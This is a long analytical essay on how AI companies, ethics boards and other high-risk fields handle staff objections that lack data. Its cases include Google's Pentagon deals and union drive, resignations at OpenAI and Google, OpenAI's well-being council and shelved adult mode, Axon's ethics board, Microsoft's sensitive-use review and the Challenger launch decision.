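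The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US senators introduced in May 2025, would apply nationwide. Congress had not passed it by January 2026. As introduced, the bill would protect reports of breaches of federal law and of failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, so an employee would not always need to allege a crime. But it is hard to show that a danger is substantial and specific when no available test measures it, and a lie that harms nobody is not such a danger.

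Without such a law, employees can lose protection by reporting a concern only to their employer. AIWI points to the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, under which the retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it.

British law has one protection that does not require staff to report a violation. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits employers from discriminating against people for their philosophical beliefs, if the beliefs are sincere, serious and worthy of respect in a democratic society. *AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal over protests* (Booth, 2026) describes a current case that relies on this protection. The engineer handed out flyers at Google DeepMind's London offices about the company's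 work for Israel, one of which read, "Is your paycheck worth this?" The claim includes discrimination over the engineer's belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes.

The engineer also claims protection as a whistleblower. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reports that this claim depends on Google having failed in a legal obligation to prevent genocide. The engineer has therefore presented the same moral objection both as a report of a violation and as a belief that needs no violation. The facts are in dispute. *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, published by the campaign group Foxglove, says that Google dismissed the engineer in October 2025. Booth gives September, and reports that Google concluded the engineer had resigned, which the engineer denies. Google DeepMind says the engineer's account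 "does not accurately reflect the facts".

A reviewer who sincerely believes that deceiving lonely people is wrong might qualify for the same protection. The protection would help the reviewer if the company punished them for that belief, but it would not require the company to answer the objection or delay the companion's release.

### Petitions

Many of the best-documented staff protests at AI companies concern military customers. Selling a model to an army is also a decision to make it available to users, and staff may have ethical objections to the sale that they did not have to the original release.

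The most successful protest was against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Google eventually gave up the contract. Google also published a set of AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), the researcher and former employee Alex Turner says these principles led Google to drop its bid for another contract, worth $10 billion, in the same year.

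The list may have helped later objectors more than the cancelled contract did, because it gave them a rule to cite. An engineer who thought a weapons project was immoral could now report it as a violation of Google's own principles. In February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions. Turner writes that the company's test now appears to be whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He objects that this is not a principle, because a principle is something "you commit to in advance". Google's staff can still dispute how the company weighs benefits and harms, but they can no longer cite a prohibition that it has broken.

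In early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, Turner tried to get a rule back by organising a petition that asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to resist. About 250 people signed within a day or two. Turner chose Dean because he thought Google would hardly notice losing 100 engineers but could not easily replace a few famous researchers. Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was challenging the Pentagon in court after refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

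Turner also spent some of his holiday writing a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. The body would have had seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud business, and could have delayed a contract by up to 10 days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but the company's AI staff would have learned of each override in a yearly report. In terms of the ladder, he was asking for a short hold and a record. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. According to Turner, the two never sent him an assessment, and members of their teams told him he would not hear back for months.

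In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing such a deal. Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate reason, unknown to him, for the silence about his proposal. Even so, his story shows how a company can set aside an objection without rejecting it. Nobody had a deadline for answering him, so Google could agree to the contract before the review was complete.

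Google staff had less influence in 2026 than in 2018. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining position. Refusing the Pentagon's terms had also become riskier for Google. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic had refused and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google's leaders could see that the same might happen to their company if they sided with their staff.

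The old protest still had an effect, though. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report in which people familiar with the talks said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier. The employees' signatures on the brief for Anthropic added to the worry that Google might back out again. A petition can make a customer nervous even if management ignores it. In this case that may have delayed the deal, but it added no binding limits.

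Employees can also appeal to the government. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories didn't need to report a violation because they were asking for a new policy. Dario Amodei later gave the essay announcing Anthropic's November delay a very similar title; the letter may have influenced him, or he may have come to the same view independently. But the letter is about the speed of the whole field, and a similar campaign against one company's companion feature would struggle to get 1,100 signatures before launch.

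### Refusing the work

OpenAI protects employees who refuse to take part in misconduct, and California's Labor Code protects those who refuse to break the law. Neither protects an engineer who refuses to work on a lawful product because they think it is wrong. Nolan reports that staff at Google DeepMind in London are asking for an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, an independent ethics body, and the return of the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance.

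Some Google DeepMind staff are pursuing their objections through a union. In May 2026, 98% of the votes cast by the company's members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) favoured seeking recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with the union. Google refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports. The talks went badly, and on 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays a CWU officer's complaint that management treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff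 on both sides.

The unions could win a ballot and still not get the right to refuse. Organisers told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that Google's lawyers consider bargaining limited to matters such as holiday pay and hours. Google has a point, because when British law imposes recognition on an employer, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to include more. Staff would then need another way to persuade Google, and Steinhorn's sources believe they have one because the London researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them. But these sources are union supporters describing their own strength, and the employees who spoke to Nolan were less confident. Threatening to stop work on Gemini would still put more pressure on Google than another letter.

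A right to refuse mainly protects the person who uses it, and it can remove the people whose doubts were most informative. Suppose the four reviewers who object to the companion feature refuse to work on it. The company can give the work to the six who like it and still launch on schedule. If it also replaces the four with people who are happy to work on companions, all ten reviewers will favour the next version, and the product team will take this as a sign that the feature has improved.

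A company could avoid this by letting staff who refuse to build a product keep their place in its review, and by recording in the release file how many people refused and why. If 20 of 50 engineers decline to work on a voice model, the release committee should want to know why before launch, though it would learn little from a single refusal. Google could fairly object that it can't plan projects if anyone may leave them at any time, so a right to refuse would probably need a notice period.

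### Resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet had the tools to understand. She did not consider advertising wrong in itself, so her objection was almost entirely about harm. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and it went ahead with the test.

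Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but thought OpenAI had announced the deal before properly settling the limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her complaint was largely about a lack of deliberation, so it fits OpenAI's reporting policy better than most ethical objections do. OpenAI had strengthened the agreement's wording on surveillance a few days before she resigned, after public criticism, so her resignation can't have caused that change. The agreement stayed in place after she left.

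Several people left Google over its own Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner was one of them. Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues. He had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner welcomed his departure as consistent with the pledge, but nothing public indicates that he left because of the Pentagon deal. None of these departures is known to have changed the contract.

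Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, worked on using AI to save energy in the electricity grid. She objected to the company's military contracts and to Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she first tried to discuss Nimbus inside the company. A senior manager refused her request to raise it at a team meeting. When she posted news articles in internal channels, she says, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a policy on aggressive language. She stopped working after Google signed the Pentagon deal and formally resigned in October.

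*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, which combined a moral objection to military work with a prediction that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good. She also published her employment agreement, which barred researchers from disparaging the company for life. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, but the military contracts did not change. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google had already changed the contracts of new employees, while researchers were demanding changes to the old ones.

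Something similar had happened at OpenAI, which published the first version of its reporting policy in October 2024 after widespread criticism of its non-disparagement agreements. At both companies, protest did more to change what staff may say than what the company sells. The protesters wanted more, but the change helps later objectors because the public can't learn about their concerns if they resign silently.

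Resigning is a sacrifice, which makes it good evidence that the person is sincere. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, for the same reason that a therapist's confidence is weak evidence that a prediction is accurate. Resigning, like refusing the work, also deprives the company of a critic. Defenders of staying argue that someone with a say in decisions can prevent worse ones. Turner replies that Hassabis had a say and that the Pentagon deal still contained no binding ethical limits. But Turner also mentions that an ethics review led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract, so people inside the company can sometimes stop a project. Someone who takes part in reviews like that has more reason to stay than someone whose messages go unanswered.

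When OpenAI (2026) published its policy, it repeated that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. This restriction can badly weaken a public warning about a dangerous capability, because the evidence is often confidential. It is less of a problem for someone who objects on principle. Once the feature is on sale, the reviewer who thinks the companion deceives lonely people can make the whole argument without revealing any test results.

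## Can an ethics board or expert council stop a release?

Most ethics boards, which companies set up to promote their own ethical behaviour, can only advise. Even if a board agreed with the reviewers who dislike the companion feature, it probably could not stop the release. No advisory body at a large AI company is known to have the power to stop a release by its own vote, except Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has to approve a few decisions about catastrophic risk. Companies have dropped products that their boards opposed, but usually something else had also gone wrong by then.

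### Designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company has to make in setting up a board. The paper is mostly about threats to people's lives and physical safety, but the same choices determine whether a board could do anything about dependence or deceit.

According to Schuett and colleagues, the board could advise the directors, oversee releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret the company's ethical principles, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. Interpreting principles could help the reviewer who calls the companion deceitful. Most companies' principles are vague, but if a board ruled that feigned affection breaks a principle of honesty, the reviewer would have a violation to report. This works only if the company takes its principles seriously. Schuett and colleagues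 also warn that if a board helps with risk assessments, other teams may do theirs less thoroughly because they expect the board to catch mistakes.

The next choice is whether the board belongs to the company. An internal board finds out more, because its members know whom to ask, but management can disband it, and an unpopular opinion may harm its members' careers. An external board is more independent and can make a contract with the company. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays into a trust several years ahead, and the trust funds the company that employs the board's members, so Meta can't easily cut the budget after a ruling it dislikes. But external boards have to rely heavily on what the company tells them. A board that received only the retention figure for the companion would probably approve its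 release.

A board's membership affects which objections it is likely to notice. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and think a diverse board is more likely to identify risks nobody has seen before. They would let a board remove a member for reasons such as breaking its code of conduct, but never for how the member decided a case. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lack this protection because leadership decides every year whether to reappoint them.

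A board's voting rules can decide the outcome. Suppose a board has eight members and needs five present to vote. If it decides by a majority of those present, as Meta's Oversight Board does, three members can be enough to oppose a launch. If it needs a majority of all its members and only five attend, all five must agree.

The timing of meetings matters even more. Google planned four meetings a year for its external council, and the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had two official ones. If a board meets every 13 weeks and the company takes two weeks to decide on a release, there is only about a 15% chance that a scheduled meeting falls within those two weeks. A board therefore needs the right to call meetings at short notice.

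The last big choice is whether the board's decisions bind the company. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board would be liability for breach of contract. If the penalty is $10 million and the launch is worth $50 million, the company can launch and pay the penalty. Schuett and colleagues also think that making an internal board's decisions legally binding would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible. In 2023, the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's, and those powers covered decisions about content, which Meta can reverse for individual posts.

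They also mention a compromise in which the company's directors could override the board if they reached the same voting majority as the board did. If six of the board's eight members opposed the companion, three quarters of the directors would have to vote to launch it. This makes a nearly unanimous objection harder to override than a narrow one. It also ensures that the directors hear the objection, which OpenAI's present rules do not.

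Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a binding board because it would take power away from them. If a board's decisions aren't binding, it can still publish its advice, its members can resign in protest, and employees may threaten to leave. These methods have had some success, but they depend on people outside the board paying attention.

### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI announced its council of outside experts on 14 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members' role is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. They have recurring meetings with the teams they advise. The company added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not promise to show the council every relevant product before launch or to answer its advice in writing. The announcement places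 the members no higher than "heard" on the ladder of standing.

The members study topics such as teenagers' use of social media, digital treatments for depression, and the effects of technology on mental health. The council had eight members according to press reports in March 2026, but OpenAI's page listed six in June, so two may have left. None of the six is a professional philosopher or ethicist. A council like this is well qualified to judge whether lonely users will become dependent on an AI companion, but it has no special expertise on whether feigned affection is wrong in itself.

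Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, which had held its first in-person session only the week before, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He had not warned his own staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", and the company spoke of treating adults like adults. It planned to launch the feature, later known as adult mode, in December.

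In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its progress, and every member objected. They warned that erotic chat could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes the response as a unanimous vote in one place and unanimous pushback in another, so the council may not have formally voted. A formal vote might have made no difference, because OpenAI had already told the members it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

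A unanimous objection from eight experts carries weight, but less than eight independent objections would. If each objection multiplied the estimated odds of harm by five, as in the tester example, eight independent ones would multiply them by about 390,000. These objections were not independent, because the members work in related fields, attended the same briefing and heard one another speak. OpenAI had also picked them for their knowledge of how technology can affect mental health, so they were more likely than most people to think of dependence. And they had no trial of erotic chat to cite. Still, OpenAI had chosen them for their judgement on this subject, so it needed a good reason to ignore them.

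One of their two predictions was easy to test. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that OpenAI was introducing in January to guess whether a user is under 18. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites the Journal's finding that at one point this software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT every week could have had access to erotic chat.

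That 12% is the share of minors the software lets through, which is easily confused with the share of all users it gets wrong. If one user in ten is a minor, software that let in half of the minors and recognised every adult would be right about 95% of users. A company can let in fewer minors by treating doubtful cases as children, but more adults will then have to prove their age.

OpenAI replied that its software performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system would be foolproof. It also stressed that adult mode would produce written smut but no pornographic images, audio or video. Neither reply, as reported, addresses the fear that adults will become dependent, and comparing the error rate with the industry's doesn't show that it is low enough for this product. Altman came closest to addressing dependence in October, before the council gave its warning, when he said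 that OpenAI had been careful because of such concerns but could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

OpenAI had reasonable arguments for its decision. Smaller companies that attract less scrutiny already run erotic chatbots, so an adult whom ChatGPT refuses may go to a worse service. The council's members also had no mandate from the adults whose choices they wanted to restrict. The council deserved to hear these arguments, preferably before OpenAI told it that the decision had been made.

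### What stopped adult mode

OpenAI had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, it postponed the launch again. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users", such as improving intelligence and personality. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also acknowledged internal concerns and technical difficulties. The company still intended to release the feature.

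Later in March the Journal published its account of the council's opposition. On 26 March OpenAI confirmed that it had put adult mode on hold indefinitely, as The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports. The company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding about the product.

OpenAI had several reasons to stop besides the expert council's objections. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the Financial Times's findings. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found this hard to reverse. When they used training data containing sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. These problems would have delayed the launch even if the council had supported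 it. Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suspects that their objection was the decisive one.

OpenAI was also cutting back generally. In the same week, it announced that it was closing Sora, its video app. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that OpenAI classed both Sora and adult mode as "side quests". No council is known to have opposed Sora, so OpenAI might have dropped adult mode even without an ethical objection.

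The council objected in January and OpenAI carried on for about two months, so the advice was not enough by itself. The Journal's report can't explain the postponement in early March, which happened before it was published. But the advice may have had more effect after it leaked than it had in private. The report embarrassed OpenAI when investors were worried about the company's reputation, which may have contributed to the decision on 26 March.

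Credit for identifying the error in age prediction belongs to both the council and the company. The council predicted that minors would get in, and the company's own figures suggested that many would. Because the objection and the measurement agree, both are harder to dismiss.

One sign that the council's argument mattered is the reason OpenAI gave for the delay. OpenAI could have said that its filters needed work, but it said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about erotic chat and attachment, which is close to what the council had been worried about. For this product, OpenAI now treats missing evidence as a reason to wait, so the burden of proof has moved to those who want the release. OpenAI may also have abandoned a troublesome product for commercial reasons and preferred to mention research. It would be better evidence of the council's influence if OpenAI dropped a profitable,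 technically ready feature that the council had opposed and no newspaper had heard of.

Employees objected too. Some appealed to OpenAI's written mission, asking whether erotica was compatible with ensuring that AI benefits humanity. One senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". That is close to an objection of principle, which a long-term study of attachment would not necessarily answer.

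In September 2026 the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in force. OpenAI has not ruled the feature out. If its filters and age checks improve, it can revive adult mode without having to answer the council. The council members would be in a better position if they and OpenAI agreed now on what the research would have to show.

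### Axon and Google

In its first report, in 2019, Axon's ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups of people than for others. Axon agreed and said it would not sell the feature. This is about as clear a success as an advisory board has had, but the objection was partly based on measurements, and Axon did not have to withdraw a product already on sale.

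The second dispute was over drones armed with Tasers. In the spring of 2022, Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use the drones only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against it. Schuett and colleagues give 67% as an example of a qualified majority. Under that rule the board could not have adopted this decision, because eight out of twelve is 66.7%.

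The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway and had started to write a public report on the safeguards they wanted for a trial. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much more ambitious plan to station Taser drones in schools and other places, with surveillance to detect a shooter. The board had never reviewed this version. Its members had pleaded with the company to hold back when they learned of the announcement, and nine of them resigned within days. Axon paused the project as the resignations became public.

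The resignations apparently helped stop the drones after the vote had failed to, but a member can resign only once. Axon replaced the board with an advisory council that, as Schuett and colleagues describe it, gives feedback on a limited number of products, with a focus on racial equity. The members most willing to oppose the company had left, and the companion project would likewise lose its four critics if they refused to work on it.

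Smith also had a serious argument. If a drone could end a school shooting in seconds, children might die because of a delay, and a board that meets twice a year is badly suited to such an urgent decision. But Axon had no working product to put in schools that summer, so waiting a few weeks for the board's opinion would not have left any school less protected.

Google announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019 and shut it down about a week later, before it had given any advice. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another appointee, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

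Schuett and colleagues blame the failure partly on how Google chose the members and suggest that a formation committee would often do better. A committee might have helped, but it couldn't have removed the disagreement over who should serve. Some people thought an ethics council should include conservatives because many of Google's users are conservative, while others thought nobody with James's views should judge what is ethical. A board that considers only measurable harms can partly avoid this problem, because its members can disagree about values and still agree on an error rate. The problem is unavoidable for a board that judges objections of principle, and its rulings will persuade only people who accept its membership.

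### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has relied more on an internal process than on a board of famous outsiders. Since 2019 its staff have had to report any planned use of AI that could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Specialists in its Office of Responsible AI then review the case and can set requirements. They consult a wider group of experts on the hardest cases.

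The companion feature would have to go through this review, because dependence is arguably a psychological injury. The review is required if an injury could occur, so a reviewer who fears dependence can get the case examined without a measurement. This is an advantage over the frontier frameworks, which leave out harms of this kind. The charge of deceit would still have to be tied to one of the three conditions.

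Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* counts more than 900 cases submitted for review since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. These figures show that staff use the process, but they do not include how many proposals the reviewers turned down. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether the review is a serious obstacle or mainly gives advice.

In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a California police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft expected the software to make more mistakes with women and minorities, which would lead to innocent people being held for questioning more often. It had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country with a poor record on freedom, but had agreed to supply an American prison. The objection to citywide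 surveillance would remain even if the software were perfectly accurate, and might grow stronger.

Microsoft's review of Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic version of a real person's voice, is closer to the companion. Microsoft saw that people could use the product to impersonate speakers and deceive listeners. After the sensitive uses review, it restricted who could buy the product, defined acceptable uses in advance and added technical safeguards. In 2022 it also withdrew a feature that was supposed to infer people's emotions from their faces, partly because experts did not agree on what "emotions" are. Without an agreed definition, a score for that feature would have been of little use.

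These examples come from Microsoft, which has reason to publicise the objections it acted on but not those it overruled. The sales it refused were also small for a company of its size. The examples still show that an internal review can lead to a refusal or a redesign without a failed evaluation, a resignation or a newspaper investigation.

### Committees that can withhold approval

Universities and hospitals have long had ethics committees that can block research on people. In the United States, federal rules require most federally funded studies with human participants to get such a committee's approval before they begin. The committee needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, but it must explain a rejection in writing and let the researcher respond.

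Under these rules, a university's leaders can stop a study that the committee has approved, but they can't allow one that it has rejected. OpenAI and Axon, by contrast, could go ahead whatever their advisers thought.

These committees can enforce principles as well as prevent harm. Researchers normally need their participants' informed consent, and they have to justify an exception even if the study is harmless. A scientist studying what happens when a chatbot feigns love for lonely people would probably have to explain the deception to a committee and tell the participants about it afterwards. A company can release the same chatbot to a million people without asking anyone, because selling a product doesn't count as research.

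But the federal rules limit the committees' power by telling them to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A committee can protect the people in a trial of a companion chatbot, but it should not reject the trial because the results might help companies make such chatbots more addictive. Researchers also complain that committees are slow, and that two committees may demand different changes to the same study. Release committees have similar reasons to be wary of a veto. They would also worry about competitors, a concern that matters less in most academic research.

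Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to address harms to society that ordinary committees leave out. Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, describe its first year, when it worked with a programme that funds AI research. Applicants had to write a short statement of their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of professors from different disciplines read the statement and could ask for improvements. The programme released no money until the applicant had completed the process.

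The panel considered 41 proposals that year. It most often raised possible harms to minority groups, the need to involve the people affected, the risk that others would misuse the research, and unrepresentative data. All 26 researchers who answered the survey were willing to go through the review again, and 15 of them (58%) felt it had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 77%.

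These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the review made projects safer. They record whether researchers believed it influenced their projects, and researchers who may apply for money again have a reason to be polite about it. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. The review did not necessarily fail the 42% who noticed no influence, because some of their projects may have needed no changes.

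The review shows that a panel can have influence without rejecting anyone. Applicants had to engage with it because their funding depended on it, and they did so at the start, when plans are easy to change. An AI company could require a similar statement before granting computing time for a new feature. The companion's designers would then have to explain the feigned affection before they had built the voice, when a redesign would take a few meetings. OpenAI, by contrast, consulted its council about adult mode after Altman had publicly announced the feature.

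### Are boards just decoration?

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", or using principles or boards mainly for public relations. They can cite much of the history of OpenAI's council. OpenAI introduced the council and adult mode on the same day, and told the members in January that it would go ahead whatever they thought. Meanwhile, it could point to a list of distinguished advisers. A board can even make an objector's position worse, because a product manager can answer the companion's critics by saying that experts have looked at the feature, without mentioning what the experts thought of it.

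Defenders of boards reply that most of the useful work happens before anyone votes. OpenAI consulted some of the future council members about its parental controls, and reports that they helped decide which controls to build first and how to word the message telling parents that their child may be in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council with informing another feature, which lets an adult name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert if the company's software and then a human reviewer find signs of a serious risk of self-harm. The alert doesn't reveal the conversation. The council members' advice may have made these features kinder and more effective without any public dispute.

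This reply is partly right. Conflicts that become public are a biased sample of what boards do, just as failed launches are a biased sample of objections. Schuett and colleagues, for example, credit Google DeepMind's internal review committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

But the known successes at OpenAI, parental controls and Trusted Contact, are protective features that the company already wanted to build. OpenAI also consulted its network of more than 260 physicians and the American Psychological Association about Trusted Contact, so it is hard to know how much the council added. Adult mode is the one known case in which the council asked OpenAI to give up something it expected to bring growth and revenue, and there the advice didn't prevail until other problems had piled up. A council that gives valuable advice on how to build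 a product still needs to be able to question whether the company should build it.

Companies could settle much of this argument by keeping better records. If OpenAI saved a dated description of each feature before the council saw it, anyone with access could compare that description with the council's advice and the version that launched. OpenAI could also publish how often it followed the advice, without revealing any details. It would then be easy to recognise a board whose advice never changes anything that matters to revenue.

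Another easy improvement would be to bar executives from announcing a product until the board has responded to it. Both Altman and Rick Smith announced their plans before their advisers had reviewed them, and after that, changing course meant retreating in public. The rule would delay an announcement by a few weeks at most and leave the final decision with the company.

It is hard for one person to influence a project early and remain independent of it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reports that OpenAI has been moving safety work closer to the researchers who build its models in order to find problems sooner. People who share a team's deadlines may find it harder to oppose the team's product. The article also reports that Chloé Bakalar, the company's head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left in 2026 after less than a year. Schuett and colleagues suggest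 that some board members could act as liaisons and attend a project's meetings. A board could send one or two members to the companion team while the design can still change, and leave the vote on the finished feature to the others.

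## How do other high-risk fields treat objections that lack data?

Space engineers, nuclear regulators and diplomats have much longer experience than AI companies with objections that staff cannot back with numbers. NASA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the State Department have written rules for handling dissent. NASA's exist partly because people died after managers rejected an objection for lack of data. American law also has rules for how government agencies should treat effects that nobody has managed to measure.

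### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, heard that the temperature at the launch pad might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' sections against hot gas. Cold makes rubber stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold O-ring to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and hot gas had leaked past some of them.

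Thiokol and NASA discussed the problem by telephone that evening. Boisjoly later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) that he could not quantify his concern, though he knew that the cold was "away from goodness". In his account, published by the Online Ethics Center, he recalls that NASA asked him for numbers several times. Someone also pointed out that gas had leaked on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that cold was not the cause.

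Even so, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by this advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, told Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then reversed the recommendation, and NASA launched the next morning. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

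Thiokol had something close to a veto that night, since Hardy would have accepted its refusal. It gave the veto up because the burden of proof had shifted. Lund told the Commission that his company normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which he and his colleagues couldn't do. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on the fatal flight. A veto is the strongest form of standing, but it has little effect if everyone expects its holder to prove that something will go wrong.

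NASA's request for numbers was reasonable in itself, and somebody could have met it. A later chapter of the Commission's report compares all the earlier flights. O-rings showed damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

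or about one in 300. On the call, people mostly compared the damaged flights with one another, which hid the pattern. The calculation would not have told them how likely a seal was to fail at 26°F, the temperature forecast for the launch, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. But it would have answered the remark about the flight at 75°F, and it takes a few minutes with a complete list of flights. If NASA had waited a day, somebody might have thought of it.

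The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a book in 1996 on the decision to launch Challenger, disputed the familiar account in which reckless managers overruled honest engineers. The Public's Radio's *40 years after challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned* summarises her idea of the "normalization of deviance": NASA knew about the leaks and studied them, but kept flying because they had not yet caused a disaster. Vaughan argued that engineers had come to accept the leaks along with managers. In her view, the managers followed NASA's rules on the last night, and those rules required numerical evidence and made no allowance for an engineer's hunch.

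The testimony supports her to some extent. In his own chart, Boisjoly explained why it had been reasonable to keep flying in normal temperatures, and he accepted that managers may hear an engineer and then decide otherwise. But six months earlier he had warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The Commission also found conduct that is hard to describe as following the rules. One NASA manager had waived a launch restriction six times in a row without the two top levels of management knowing. Another decided not to tell them about Thiokol's objection, so the people who approved the launch never heard of it.

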